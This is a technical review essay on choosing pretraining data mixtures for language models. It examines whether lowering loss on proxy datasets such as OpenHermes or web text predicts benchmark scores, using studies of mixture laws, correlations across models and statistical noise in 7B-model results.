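Veličković and colleagues also prove that a model's average loss can be close to zero on strings it copies wrongly. The proof covers transformers, the usual design for language models, with most common ways of encoding token positions. If such a model copies ever longer stretches of some string of 0s and 1s with complete certainty, there are other long strings, each with one digit changed, that it copies wrongly, and its average loss on them approaches zero as they get longer. When the researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 4B to copy long runs of zeros ending in a one, they saw the same trend, with some noise.

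In real text, too, only a small fraction of tokens seem to be informative about benchmark scores. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) measured the perplexity of 32 models on about 8 billion tokens of ordinary text and compared each token's perplexity with the models' scores on 89 benchmarks. Most tokens had no relation to the scores, but a small fraction were strongly related to them. Some of those strong relations must be due to chance, since the study tested billions of tokens on only 32 models.

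Average loss still often predicts benchmark scores because nearly every kind of token, including answers, becomes easier to predict when a model gets larger or trains for longer. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), models with lower perplexity on short held-out texts consistently do better on short-text tasks. The relation is much weaker for long documents, which *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* attributes to averaging over all tokens.

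Changing the mixture is different from changing model size, because more of one domain means less of another. A model trained on more forum posts and fewer encyclopedia articles may get better at everyday phrasing and worse at names and dates. A strong link between loss and scores across models of different sizes is therefore weak evidence for a link across mixtures.

### Differences between the proxy and the benchmarks

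A proxy dataset can differ from a benchmark in topic, format or style. OpenHermes answers are often explanations addressed to a user, while an MMLU answer is one of four letters. Some of what helps a model predict OpenHermes will therefore not help it on MMLU.

Suppose writing an answer means choosing its content and then its wording. By the chain rule of probability, the model's divergence from the proxy text is its divergence on content plus its average divergence on wording given the content. A mixture can lower the loss by reducing either. In a 200-token answer, predicting the wording better by 0.01 nats per token lowers the total loss by 2.0 nats. Raising the probability of the right content from 10% to 74% lowers it by the same amount.

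The mixture that Shukor and colleagues fitted to OpenHermes is hard to interpret. StackExchange got 13.5% of the tokens, four times its proportional share, and Wikipedia got none before the manual correction. StackExchange posts answer questions, as OpenHermes does, so they may teach a model to solve problems, or only how a helpful reply usually looks. Wikipedia is full of facts but isn't written as replies. It may have got no tokens because the web pages already supply most of those facts, or only because encyclopedia prose is a poor guide to the wording of chatbot answers. We can't tell from the loss which explanation is right for either source.

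Veličković and colleagues give an extreme example of lower loss going with lower accuracy when the test text differs from the training text. They trained a small transformer to decide whether a string of up to 16 digits contains an odd number of 1s, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, copies with lower loss were more accurate, and the Pearson correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94. On strings of 128 digits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses. Transformers are notoriously bad at this task on long strings, so the result doesn't show what is typical of language benchmarks.

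### Choosing the minimum

Choosing the mixture with the lowest predicted loss also introduces a bias, because that mixture tends to be one whose loss the fitted formula underestimates. Suppose 1,000 candidate mixtures all have the same true loss, and the formula's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the lowest predicted loss will be 0.032 below the true loss.

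Real mixtures differ in their true losses. If those losses have standard deviation s and the prediction errors have standard deviation e, both normal and independent, then on average a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the winner's predicted advantage is real. With s = 0.02 and e = 0.01, that fraction is 80%. Among mixtures already close to the best, s might be only 0.005, which lowers the fraction to 20%.

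A smooth formula makes similar errors for similar mixtures, so there are far fewer than 1,000 independent chances for an error to mislead the choice of mixture. But errors usually grow outside the range of weights covered by the small runs, and several weights of the OpenHermes mixture lie outside that range. A developer can detect this kind of error by training a model on the chosen mixture and measuring the model's proxy loss.

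That check won't detect the same problem in the proxy dataset. Part of the proxy loss reflects abilities that benchmarks also test, and part is specific to the dataset. Moving away from a poor mixture will probably improve both. Close to the minimum, the shared part may have stopped improving while the dataset-specific part can still fall slightly, in which case further optimisation lowers the loss without raising scores, or even reduces them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

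The more mixture weights the optimiser can adjust, the more closely it can tailor a model to the quirks of the proxy dataset. A SlimPajama mixture has six free weights, which leaves little room to fit the quirks of OpenHermes, but there is much more room with the 287 free weights of a mixture over the 288 domains in *LinMix*.

### Why the mixture changes the loss

The mixture laws were chosen because they fit, and they don't explain why domains affect one another's losses. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) proposes an explanation that builds on an older idea about model size, the "quantization model". In this model, knowledge consists of separate skills, and the k-th most common skill occurs with a frequency proportional to k^−α, where α is greater than 1. A model with room for N skills learns the N most common ones. Its loss comes from the skills it hasn't learned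 and shrinks as a power of N, as in the standard scaling laws.

Dai and Zheng then assume that all domains share their common skills, such as basic grammar, and that each has its own rare ones. The model learns the shared skills whatever the mixture, and its remaining capacity is divided among the domains' rare skills. If the model learns domain i's skills down to rank xᵢ, its loss on that domain is cᵢxᵢ^−bᵢ plus a constant, where cᵢ reflects how much a missing skill raises the loss and bᵢ = αᵢ − 1. Training settles on the values of xᵢ that minimise the sum of these losses, each multiplied by its domain's weight hᵢ, within the model's total capacity.

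Suppose there are two domains with b = c = 1 and the model has room for 100 skills, ignoring the shared ones. The best cut-offs are proportional to the square roots of the weights. With a 50/50 mixture, the model learns 50 skills from each domain and has a loss of 0.020 on both. With an 80/20 mixture, it learns 67 and 33, and the losses are 0.015 and 0.030. Loss on the second domain rises because its skills now matter less to the training loss, so the model learns more of the first domain's skills instead.

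This can't be the whole explanation, because it implies that the best training mixture is always the target blend itself. Training on the target blend would already minimise exactly the sum that the developer cares about. Shukor and colleagues found that the two almost never match. Dai and Zheng therefore add a term for skills that the model has room for but has not seen often enough to learn well:

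Lᵢ ≈ cᵢxᵢ^−bᵢ + Aᵢ(Dhᵢ)^−aᵢ + Eᵢ

D is the amount of training data, so Dhᵢ is the amount from domain i, and Eᵢ is a constant. Domains that are harder to learn have a larger second term, and the best mixture gives them extra weight. In the example, if the second terms are 0.001/h₁ and 0.004/h₂ and the target counts both domains equally, the best mixture is about 42/58.

Dai and Zheng derive the formula for linear regression, which is much simpler than a language model, but it fits language models well. They tested it on the 64 models with 1B parameters from *RegMix*. On mixtures left out of the fitting, its average error was 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for the additive law, and it used 85 constants instead of 595. The formula also predicts how the best mixture changes with scale. Dai and Zheng used runs with 122M parameters and 10 billion tokens to predict the best SlimPajama mixture for a 1B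 model trained on 30 billion tokens. That model reached the same loss as one trained on the average-loss mixture that Shukor and colleagues found with much larger runs.

All these tests measured loss on domains in the training mixture. Dai and Zheng leave unseen domains and downstream tasks to future work, so the theory doesn't yet cover OpenHermes or any benchmark.

Dai and Zheng's work hints at how benchmark scores would change, although they don't draw this conclusion. If a model learns the common skills under any mixture, changing the mixture mainly changes which rare skills it learns. Scores on a benchmark that needs only common skills would hardly move. Scores on a benchmark that needs rare skills missing from the proxy text could fall as the proxy loss improves, because the model would use capacity for other skills instead.

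### Equal loss, different scores

An older objection is that models with the same loss can differ in what they have learned. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed this with artificial text. Because they knew the rules that generated the text, they could calculate its entropy, which was 3.196 for sentences from a random grammar. Their models learned to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. The researchers measured what each model had learned by training a simple classifier on its internal representations and testing the classifier on questions about the sentences' grammatical structure.

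| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Trained to do badly on later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of true probabilities has zero divergence from the text but the worst results. Liu, Xie and colleagues also found that accuracy kept rising after the loss had levelled off, and that larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss. The better models were at flatter minima, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss less.

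These results don't apply directly to few-shot benchmarks, which take a model's answers from its output probabilities. Two models that give the same probabilities to every text, including the benchmark questions, must get the same score. The probability table did badly because the classifier needed useful internal representations, which the table lacked. For mixture selection, the risk is that two models can have the same loss on the proxy text but different probabilities on the benchmark text.

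Later studies found that lower loss does not always mean better scores in ordinary next-token models either. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small. Lower pretraining loss usually went with better downstream results, but three of the five groups of models included cases where it went with worse ones. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a model with 64 wide layers had a clearly lower training loss than one with 256 narrow layers after the same 250 billion tokens, yet did slightly worse on tasks. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared two 130M models whose losses differed by 0.017, and their average accuracies were 41.7% and 42.0%. This is weak evidence, because models this small are close to guessing on several of the tasks.

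The most informative of these studies is by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*. They changed the training algorithm to favour updates that help with several data sources at once. With 3B parameters, the pretraining loss was nearly the same for the standard algorithm (1.606) and theirs (1.602), but average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 37.1% to 40.3%. Accuracy rose from 44% to 59% on GSM8K (school maths word problems) but fell from 32.8% to 29.6% on GPQA (hard science questions).

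Loss on other text did fall, by 0.012 on a separate corpus and by an average of 0.032 on the benchmarks' own text. This is evidence in favour of proxy datasets, because loss on well-chosen outside text reflected a difference that the pretraining loss did not. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried Muon, another training algorithm. It lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029 and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points, so lower loss and higher scores often go together.

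The models in these studies differ in training algorithm, design or weight decay. A developer comparing mixtures keeps all of these fixed, which removes some reasons loss and scores might diverge.

### What the method predicts

If the method works, then among models that differ only in their data mixture, those with lower proxy loss should have higher benchmark scores. This also has to be true among the best few mixtures, since a developer would never choose one of the bad ones. The proxy loss should also rank the models better than the average loss over the training domains does, or there is no reason to use a proxy dataset.

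If loss on OpenHermes reflects general ability, it should track scores on many kinds of benchmark, including ones that look nothing like a chatbot's answer. If it mostly reflects format and style, it should track scores on question-answering tests well but scores on tests of code or factual recall poorly, and rewriting the OpenHermes answers in a different style with the same content would change the fitted mixture considerably. If averaging over all tokens is a serious problem, loss on the answer tokens alone should be a better guide than loss on whole texts.

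At full size, a model trained on the fitted mixture should have a lower proxy loss than models trained on equal, proportional or average-loss weights. It should also have higher scores, by more than the usual difference between two runs on the same mixture. If its proxy loss is lower but its scores are no higher, the fitted law worked and the proxy dataset was the wrong target. If the problem is too much optimisation of the proxy loss, a mixture partway between the proportional weights and the fitted ones should score at least as well as the fitted mixture, despite its higher proxy loss.

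## Correlations among models that differ only in their mixture

The most direct way to test whether lower proxy loss goes with higher benchmark scores is to train many models that differ only in their mixture, keeping the architecture, number of parameters, token budget and training settings the same. Researchers then measure each model's loss on several candidate proxy datasets and its accuracy on a set of benchmarks, and calculate a correlation across the models for each candidate. Size and training length have to be fixed because larger or longer-trained models improve on nearly everything at once.

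This design shows which loss best orders the sampled models by score, but not what happens when a developer minimises that loss. The mixtures are random, so most are mediocre, and a loss may distinguish bad mixtures from decent ones but not decent ones from the best. Minimising the loss may also lead to a mixture unlike any in the sample. Loss and score may also correlate only because both depend on a third factor, such as the amount of web text in the mixture.

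### Web text and Wikipedia on the Pile

Liu and colleagues also measured benchmark scores for the 64 models with 1B parameters on which they had tested their predicted rankings. They drew the models' mixtures of Pile domains at random around the domains' natural proportions, so some mixtures are close to those proportions and others are very lopsided. Each model's score is its average over 13 benchmarks, with zero to five solved examples in the prompt. The scores ranged from 43.7% to 47.9%.

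Scores varied much more on some benchmarks than others. The best model beat the worst by 14.6 points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and by 10.4 on HellaSwag. On Social IQA, which has three-option questions about social situations, all 64 models scored between 32.4% and 33.9%, while guessing would score 33.3%. On LogiQA, where guessing among four options would score 25%, they scored between 23.2% and 27.7%, and the model with the worst overall average did best. Any correlation between a loss and scores on these two benchmarks is therefore mostly noise. The researchers left out MMLU and the maths test GSM8K because models of this size scored close to guessing on the first and close to zero on the second.

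Loss on Pile-CC, the Pile's general web text, had the strongest correlation with scores on most of the benchmarks. For HellaSwag, the correlation was close to 1.0. The researchers reversed the sign of the loss before calculating, so a value near 1.0 means that the models with the lowest loss had the highest accuracy. They had expected loss on Wikipedia to be the best guide to scores. Wikipedia has a reputation for quality, several of the benchmarks draw on its text, and loss on Wikipedia articles has long been a standard measure of language models.

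The published mixtures and scores suggest one reason. Here are the first 56 of the 64 models, grouped by how much of their training text came from Pile-CC.

| Share of Pile-CC | Models | Mean score | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 9 | 45.0% | 43.7–46.2% |
| 10% to 30% | 31 | 46.3% | 45.5–47.2% |
| Over 30% | 16 | 47.2% | 46.7–47.9% |

Every model in the last group beat every model in the first. The worst of the 56 models trained on 0.6% web text, a third biomedical papers and a quarter arXiv, while the best trained on 62% web text. Across all 56, the rank correlation between the Pile-CC share and the average score is 0.89, without using any loss. A model that trains on more web text predicts web text better, so loss on Pile-CC probably gives the developer much of the same information as the share they already know.

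The relation is weaker among the better mixtures, which are the ones a developer has to choose between. Among the 16 models with the most web text, the rank correlation between share and score falls to 0.41, and their scores span only 1.1 points. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because any correlation shrinks when the models compared are more alike.

The later papers *Domain2Vec* and *RegMix-D* (2026) minimise loss on Pile-CC because of this correlation. *RegMix-D* changes the mixture during training, and its models had a lower Pile-CC loss and a higher average score over 13 benchmarks than a model trained on the original RegMix mixture.

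### Question-and-answer text on SlimPajama

Belenki and colleagues compared more kinds of proxy, using 510M-parameter models trained on SlimPajama mixtures for up to 25 billion tokens. They measured loss on held-out text from each of the seven training domains and on four question-answering sets: the easy and hard halves of ARC, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and MultiRC (reading comprehension). They tested accuracy on ten other benchmarks, five that require written answers and five that are multiple choice.

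| Loss measured on | All ten benchmarks | Written answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four question-answering sets, average | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| C4 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Common Crawl | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Books | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Seven training domains, average | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Wikipedia | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| StackExchange | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| arXiv | −0.23 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
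| GitHub | −0.34 | −0.26 | −0.31 |

These are rank correlations with the sign reversed, so a positive number means models with lower loss tended to have higher accuracy. (The paper calls them absolute values, but absolute values can't be negative.) The −0.34 for GitHub means models that predicted code better tended to score lower on the benchmarks.

The fixed token budget helps explain the GitHub result. The main way to get a low loss on GitHub is to train on a lot of code, which leaves fewer tokens for everything else. The ten benchmarks cover trivia, reading comprehension, word prediction and common sense, but not code or mathematics, so training on more code brought little visible benefit. With a few programming tests among the ten, the correlation for GitHub would probably have been higher, and perhaps positive.

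In the table, average loss over the training domains, which many earlier methods minimise, has a correlation of only 0.28 with accuracy. This average gives GitHub, arXiv and StackExchange the same weight as C4 and Common Crawl, although loss on the first three correlates with accuracy in the opposite direction. Loss on a set of outside texts correlates far more strongly with accuracy, as supporters of the proxy-loss objective would predict.

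Belenki and colleagues trained models of this size on 55 mixtures. If the table includes all of them, the 95% interval is roughly 0.74 to 0.91 for question-answering text's correlation of 0.84, and roughly 0.63 to 0.86 for C4's 0.77. The advantage of question-answering text over ordinary web text is therefore uncertain, although both are clearly better than Wikipedia.

Loss on a benchmark's own text can also be a poor predictor of accuracy on that benchmark. The correlation between the two was 0.90 for ARC's easy half, but 0.45 for its hard half and only 0.25 for MultiRC. The losses cover the question as well as the correct answer, and MultiRC's questions come with long passages, so most of its loss measures how well the model predicts the passage. Yet MultiRC's loss had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on the ten other benchmarks, so it seems to have worked more as a sample of ordinary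 English prose than as a reading test.

### Reputation, coverage and resemblance

In both studies, loss on Wikipedia, the text with the best reputation, predicted benchmark scores less well than loss on ordinary web pages. Wikipedia is known for being accurate, edited and informative, but how well loss on it tracks scores also depends on the benchmarks and the mixtures being compared. With different benchmarks, loss on the same Wikipedia articles might have been the best predictor.

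These benchmarks were poorly suited to measuring the benefit of training on Wikipedia. Natural Questions, one of the ten, asks factual questions that people typed into a search engine, and 1B models in the same study answered fewer than 4% of them correctly. With scores that low, the benchmark can't measure whether Wikipedia text taught the models more facts. Loss on Wikipedia might be a better guide for larger models, which recall more facts, but neither study calculated these correlations for models with more than 1B parameters.

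Liu and colleagues suggest that Pile-CC works because a web crawl covers almost every topic and style. They also measured the 64 models' losses on text from about a hundred individual websites in C4. More than 85% of the sites, including the video game site ign.com, gave nearly the same pattern of correlations as Pile-CC.

A proxy dataset can be narrow and still track benchmark scores, which is some evidence against the coverage explanation. Losses on text from one video-game site tracked the benchmarks about as well as losses on the whole crawl. The best proxies in Belenki and colleagues' table are also narrow. The easy half of ARC, without solved examples, is about 75,000 tokens of school science questions, and loss on it had a correlation of 0.84 with the ten benchmarks. Coverage may still matter in the training text, because a model trained on many kinds of web page is better prepared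 for varied everyday tasks.

Resemblance between the text and the benchmark explains more of the pattern. HellaSwag's passages come from how-to articles on the web and from video captions, which fits its near-perfect correlation with loss on web text. LAMBADA's passages come from novels. Two of Liu and colleagues' models both took 10.1% of their tokens from Pile-CC, but one also took 21.6% from Project Gutenberg's old books and the other took none. The model trained on the books scored higher on LAMBADA (30.8% against 26.9%) and slightly lower on HellaSwag (36.1% against 36.9%). This is what we would expect if text helps most on benchmarks that resemble it, but the rest of the mixtures differed too, so the comparison is only an illustration.

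Loss on a training domain depends heavily on that domain's share of the mixture, so its correlation with benchmark scores largely reflects whether training on more of that domain helps. Loss on a dataset outside the mixture can fall only if the mixture as a whole becomes more useful for predicting that text, which makes it a better summary of the mixture.

OpenHermes is outside the mixture and consists of questions and answers, like the proxies that did best on SlimPajama. That is a reason to expect it to be a good proxy, but neither study measured loss on it. Its answers are also much longer than ARC's, which leaves more room for style to affect the loss.

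### Loss on the answers alone

If averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal, an alternative is to measure only the probability that a model gives to the correct answers of benchmark questions. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,050 models, with three runs from different random starting points for each combination of 25 training sets and 14 model sizes from 4M to 1B parameters. The training sets differ in filtering and deduplication as well as in mixture, so the design isolates the effect of mixture less strictly than the one above.

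They measure decision accuracy, the share of all 300 pairs of training sets for which comparing small models correctly identifies the set that gives the higher average score at 1B parameters. Comparing 150M models by accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks identified the better set in about 80% of pairs.

Very small models guess on many benchmarks, and there the probability they gave the correct answer was more useful than their accuracy. Using this probability gave decision accuracy above 80% for MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, with 0.01% of the compute needed to train the full-size models. The small models could not solve the programming tests, so their accuracy on them provided no information.

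Two mathematics benchmarks remained almost unpredictable. When the researchers replaced accuracy at 1B parameters with the probability of the correct answer, the correlations for the mathematics benchmarks also rose above 80%. The small models' loss on maths answers therefore predicted the large models' loss but not their accuracy, so the first of the two assumptions behind proxy loss held and the second failed.

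Magnusson and colleagues also found that, at small sizes, the total probability of all the answer options, right and wrong, was about as good a guide as the probability of the right one. A model can raise that total without knowing any answers if it has read more similar text. This suggests, as they also propose, that the probability of the right answer may partly reflect how much of that text a model has read. As the compute used for the small models approached that of the full-size ones, plain accuracy became the better guide, and the probability of the right answer sometimes became a worse one.

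They also measured how much scores vary between runs on the same data. At 1B parameters, the standard deviation on individual benchmarks reached 2 percentage points for some training sets, which is larger than the whole range of Social IQA scores across Liu and colleagues' 64 mixtures. Averaging over 13 benchmarks reduces the noise, but with only one run per mixture, a gap of a few tenths of a point between two good mixtures could easily be chance.

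*Olmix*, the method used for the open Olmo 3 models, adopts this kind of proxy. It measures loss on correct answers in bits per byte, which is the total loss on an answer divided by its length in bytes instead of tokens. For mathematics and code, the answer is a human-written solution. The main gain it reports over token-proportional weights, 11.6%, is also in bits per byte, the quantity the method is designed to lower. *Olmix* relies on earlier studies to link lower bits per byte to higher accuracy.

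### Good agreement and bad choices

A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice, because a developer uses only the top of the ranking. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) illustrates this with the DataDecide models. If a small model ranked the 25 training sets perfectly except for putting the worst one first, it would get only 24 of the 300 pairs wrong, a decision accuracy of 92%. But the developer would pick the worst training set, which at 1B parameters scores 7.6 points of accuracy below the best. None of the smaller sizes had a decision accuracy above 89%.

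The same arithmetic applies to Spearman's coefficient. If a ranking of n models is perfect except that it puts the worst model first, the coefficient is 1 − 6/(n + 1), which is 0.77 for 25 models, 0.89 for 55 and 0.91 for 64. The value for 55 is higher than any figure in the last column-by-column comparison on SlimPajama, including the 0.84 for question-answering text.

Errors this concentrated are unlikely. A noisy proxy usually misranks many mixtures slightly, and the mixture with the lowest loss would rarely score badly. But the correlation alone can't rule them out. The gap in benchmark score between the mixture with the lowest proxy loss and the best mixture in the sample would be more useful.

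### The capacity-aware mixture law

Each of these correlations uses one proxy and one model size. The capacity-aware mixture law, by Li and colleagues, predicts benchmark scores from many losses together and allows the best mixture to vary with model size.

Like Dai and Zheng, they treat training as the division of a limited number of parameters among different kinds of text. They assume that every dataset is a blend of a few hidden domains, and five hidden domains gave the most accurate predictions. Write ηᵢ for the share of hidden domain i in the training text, which follows from the mixture. If the model devotes mᵢ parameters to that domain, the loss on it is a constant plus Aᵢ/mᵢ^aᵢ. Training chooses the mᵢ to minimise the total training loss, and they must add up to the model's size M. Solving this gives the loss on a validation set:

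L = C + K₁/(η₁^α₁ × M^β₁) + … + K_k/(η_k^α_k × M^β_k)

Here βᵢ = aᵢ and αᵢ = aᵢ/(aᵢ + 1), while C and the Kᵢ are constants.

If all the βᵢ were equal, M would affect every term in the same way and the best mixture would be the same at every size. It changes with size because the exponents differ. For example, with two hidden domains that have K = 1 and exponents β = 1 and β = 0.5, the best split is about 59/41 at M = 1 and about 35/65 at M = 16. The larger model has already removed most of the loss it can on the first domain, so extra text helps more in the second. The derivation assumes that the exponents are nearly equal, so it is least exact when the best mixture changes most with size.

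Li and colleagues saw this kind of difference in real models. They trained models of three sizes on a mix of mathematics and knowledge text (mainly textbooks and reference works). Going from the small model to the large one lowered the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium did, and the loss on knowledge text 4.3 times as much, so mathematics levelled off sooner. Their fitted law therefore gives larger models more knowledge text and less mathematics and code.

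A second formula turns losses into scores. For each benchmark, with N validation losses L₁ to L_N,

accuracy = C + A / (1 + exp(k₁L₁ + … + k_NL_N + B))

This is an S-shaped curve that flattens at the benchmark's lowest and highest possible accuracy. Each benchmark has its own constants, so the coefficients k can give mathematics losses a large weight for a mathematics test and almost none for a trivia test. Li and colleagues needed more than 200 validation sets to predict scores accurately. They fitted the curves for 14 benchmarks to 80 saved models and tested them on 20 other models, and the errors were small.

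This is weaker evidence about mixtures than it looks, because the 100 saved models span several sizes and many stages of training. They differ so much in general ability that a formula can predict their scores well without being able to distinguish two mixtures at the same size. The formula also has over 200 coefficients fitted to only 80 models, so many sets of coefficients would fit equally well, and the fitted values don't show which losses matter.

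The better test of the formulas is how well the mixture they lead to performs. Li and colleagues fitted the law to models with 12M to 150M parameters active on each token, with 11 mixtures at each size. One was a hand-designed blend of English, Chinese, code, mathematics and knowledge text, and the other ten each raised or lowered one of those five components by 20%. The mixtures differed only in a final stage of 20 billion tokens, after ordinary pretraining. The researchers then used the law to choose a mixture for a model with 55B parameters, of which 1.2B are active on each token.

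| Mixture chosen by | Weighted average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Capacity-aware law | 0.532 |
| Shukor and colleagues' law | 0.526 |
| Ye and colleagues' law | 0.519 |
| Search on small models, ignoring size | 0.514 |
| Hand-designed, the best of many tried at full size | 0.496 |

The search took less compute than training the large model once, and less than half of what the other methods needed. The advantage over hand design is substantial, but the 0.006 advantage over Shukor and colleagues' law is not. The new mixture solved about five more of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, which alone adds 0.0045 to the weighted average. Shukor and colleagues' mixture did better on the two mathematics tests. The comparison also changes both the law and how the search was divided across model sizes, because Li and colleagues concentrated their own search on the smallest and largest of the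 small models but gave the other laws an even spread.

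## Full-size models trained on mixtures fitted to an instruction dataset

To test whether minimising the loss on OpenHermes helps at full size, Shukor and colleagues trained four 7B-parameter models, each on 150 billion tokens of SlimPajama, and changed only the mixture. They used the additive law fitted to their small runs to choose one mixture that minimised the average loss over the seven training domains and another that minimised the loss on OpenHermes. The third mixture weighted every domain equally, and the fourth weighted each domain in proportion to its number of tokens.

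| Domain | Average-loss | OpenHermes | Equal | Token-proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 12.1% | 36.9% | 14.3% | 52.2% |
| C4 | 25.1% | 27.8% | 14.3% | 26.7% |
| StackExchange | 17.9% | 13.5% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Wikipedia | 17.0% | 1.0% | 14.3% | 3.8% |
| arXiv | 9.6% | 9.4% | 14.3% | 4.6% |
| Books | 9.5% | 4.8% | 14.3% | 4.2% |
| GitHub | 8.0% | 6.6% | 14.3% | 5.2% |
| Web text in total | 37.2% | 64.7% | 28.6% | 78.9% |

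(The published average-loss weights add up to 99.2%.)

The OpenHermes mixture reassigns about 18% of the tokens in the token-proportional mixture. Common Crawl loses 15 percentage points and Wikipedia nearly 3, and most of that goes to StackExchange and arXiv. The average-loss mixture reassigns about 41%. It gives Wikipedia more than 25 billion tokens, compared with 1.5 billion under the OpenHermes weights, where Wikipedia's 1% share was set by hand.

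The average-loss mixture is probably not an artefact of the additive law, because a quite different method gives a similar mixture. *DoGE* (2023) weights each domain by how well training on it carries over to the others. On SlimPajama, with a search model of 82M parameters, it assigned 27% of the tokens to C4, 21% to Common Crawl, 17% to StackExchange and 15% to Wikipedia. Turning that mixture into Shukor and colleagues' average-loss mixture means reassigning about 11% of the tokens, whereas turning their average-loss mixture into their OpenHermes mixture means reassigning 27%, so the choice of target changed the mixture more than the choice of method did here.

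The model trained on the mixture fitted to average loss had the lowest average loss of the four, and the model trained on the mixture fitted to OpenHermes loss had the lowest loss on OpenHermes. So the first of the two assumptions behind proxy loss held here, even though these models were five times the size of the largest search model and used a learning-rate schedule that the law had not been fitted to.

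### Scores of the 7B models

Shukor and colleagues then tested the four models on CORE and on eight separate benchmarks. These include PIQA, which has questions about everyday physical tasks, and WinoGrande, where the model must pick which of two nouns a sentence refers to.

| Benchmark | OpenHermes | Average-loss | Equal | Token-proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE tasks (median) | 58 | 56 | 53 | 52 |
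| MMLU | 37 | 32 | 30 | 25 |
| BoolQ | 67 | 60 | 46 | 51 |
| ARC-Easy | 70 | 71 | 70 | 70 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40 | 40 | 40 | 43 |
| PIQA | 79 | 79 | 78 | 79 |
| Social IQA | 53 | 52 | 51 | 53 |
| HellaSwag | 72 | 72 | 70 | 71 |
| WinoGrande | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The table supports Shukor and colleagues' conclusion that the OpenHermes model is better overall, but outside CORE its whole advantage comes from MMLU and BoolQ. Averaged over the other six benchmarks, the two fitted mixtures both score 63.2, compared with 62.3 for equal weights and 63.5 for the token-proportional mixture. Fitting the mixture therefore gave no gain over token-proportional weights on those tests. On CORE, the OpenHermes model scores 6 points higher than the token-proportional one. The average-loss model gets 4 of those points, and choosing OpenHermes as the target instead of the training domains accounts for the other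 2.

The 12-point difference on MMLU may not be entirely a difference in knowledge. The token-proportional model scored 25%, the same as guessing, yet it had the best score on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. Li and colleagues found that small models could be stuck at 25% on MMLU because they hadn't learned to connect an answer with its letter, rather than because they didn't know the answers. If the test used the usual letter scoring, part of the 12 points may reflect how well each model had learned the format. Training on more question-and-answer text from StackExchange might help with that, but so might many other things.

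BoolQ has a similar problem. It consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and about 62% of the answers in its validation set are "yes", so always answering "yes" would beat three of the four models. Those three models' scores of 46, 51 and 60 may differ mainly because of how often each model picks "yes". Only the OpenHermes model, at 67, clearly does better than always answering "yes".

The CORE figure is the median score over the suite's 22 tasks, which is the mean of the 11th and 12th highest scores. A mixture can change the other scores considerably without changing the median, as long as each stays above or below the middle two. The usual CORE average would include those changes. Its margin of error would also be easier to estimate, because the error in a median depends on how close together the middle scores are.

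### Question sampling and run-to-run variation

Two kinds of chance could produce gaps like these. One is the choice of test questions. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). On MMLU, with 14,042 questions, a score of 37% has a standard error of 0.41 points. On ARC-Challenge, with 1,172 questions, a score of 43% has a standard error of 1.45 points. The standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Question sampling alone would produce a gap larger than 1.96 times that value only one time in twenty.

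| Benchmark | Questions | Models compared | Gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | OpenHermes and average-loss | 5 | 1.1 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | OpenHermes and average-loss | 7 | 2.3 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | OpenHermes and equal | 2 | 1.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | Token-proportional and OpenHermes | 3 | 4.0 |

The MMLU and BoolQ gaps are far too large to be explained by which questions the benchmarks happen to include. The ARC-Challenge gap, the only clear win for the token-proportional mixture, is within the margin of error. That margin is somewhat too wide because it treats the two models' answers as independent, although both answered the same questions and probably got many of the same ones right. If exactly one of the two was right on a quarter of the questions, the margin would shrink to 2.9 points and a gap of 3 points would be borderline. The published scores are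 also rounded to whole numbers, so any gap could be off by nearly a point.

Scores also vary by chance when a model is trained again on the same mixture from different starting parameters or with the data in a different order. Shukor and colleagues trained one model per mixture, so we can't estimate the size of this variation from their results, and adding test questions wouldn't help.

Evidence from smaller models suggests that the random seed matters. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) trained 1.3B models on 100 billion tokens, with SlimPajama as one of two datasets, and repeated one design with eight random seeds. Accuracy varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, 3 on BoolQ and between 1 and 3 on most other multiple-choice tests, though HellaSwag was fairly stable. Accuracy still varied when the data order was fixed and only the starting parameters changed. A 3-point difference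 is much smaller than the 7-point BoolQ gap between the two fitted mixtures, but it is as large as their ARC-Challenge gap. The differences on PIQA, Social IQA and WinoGrande could all easily be noise.

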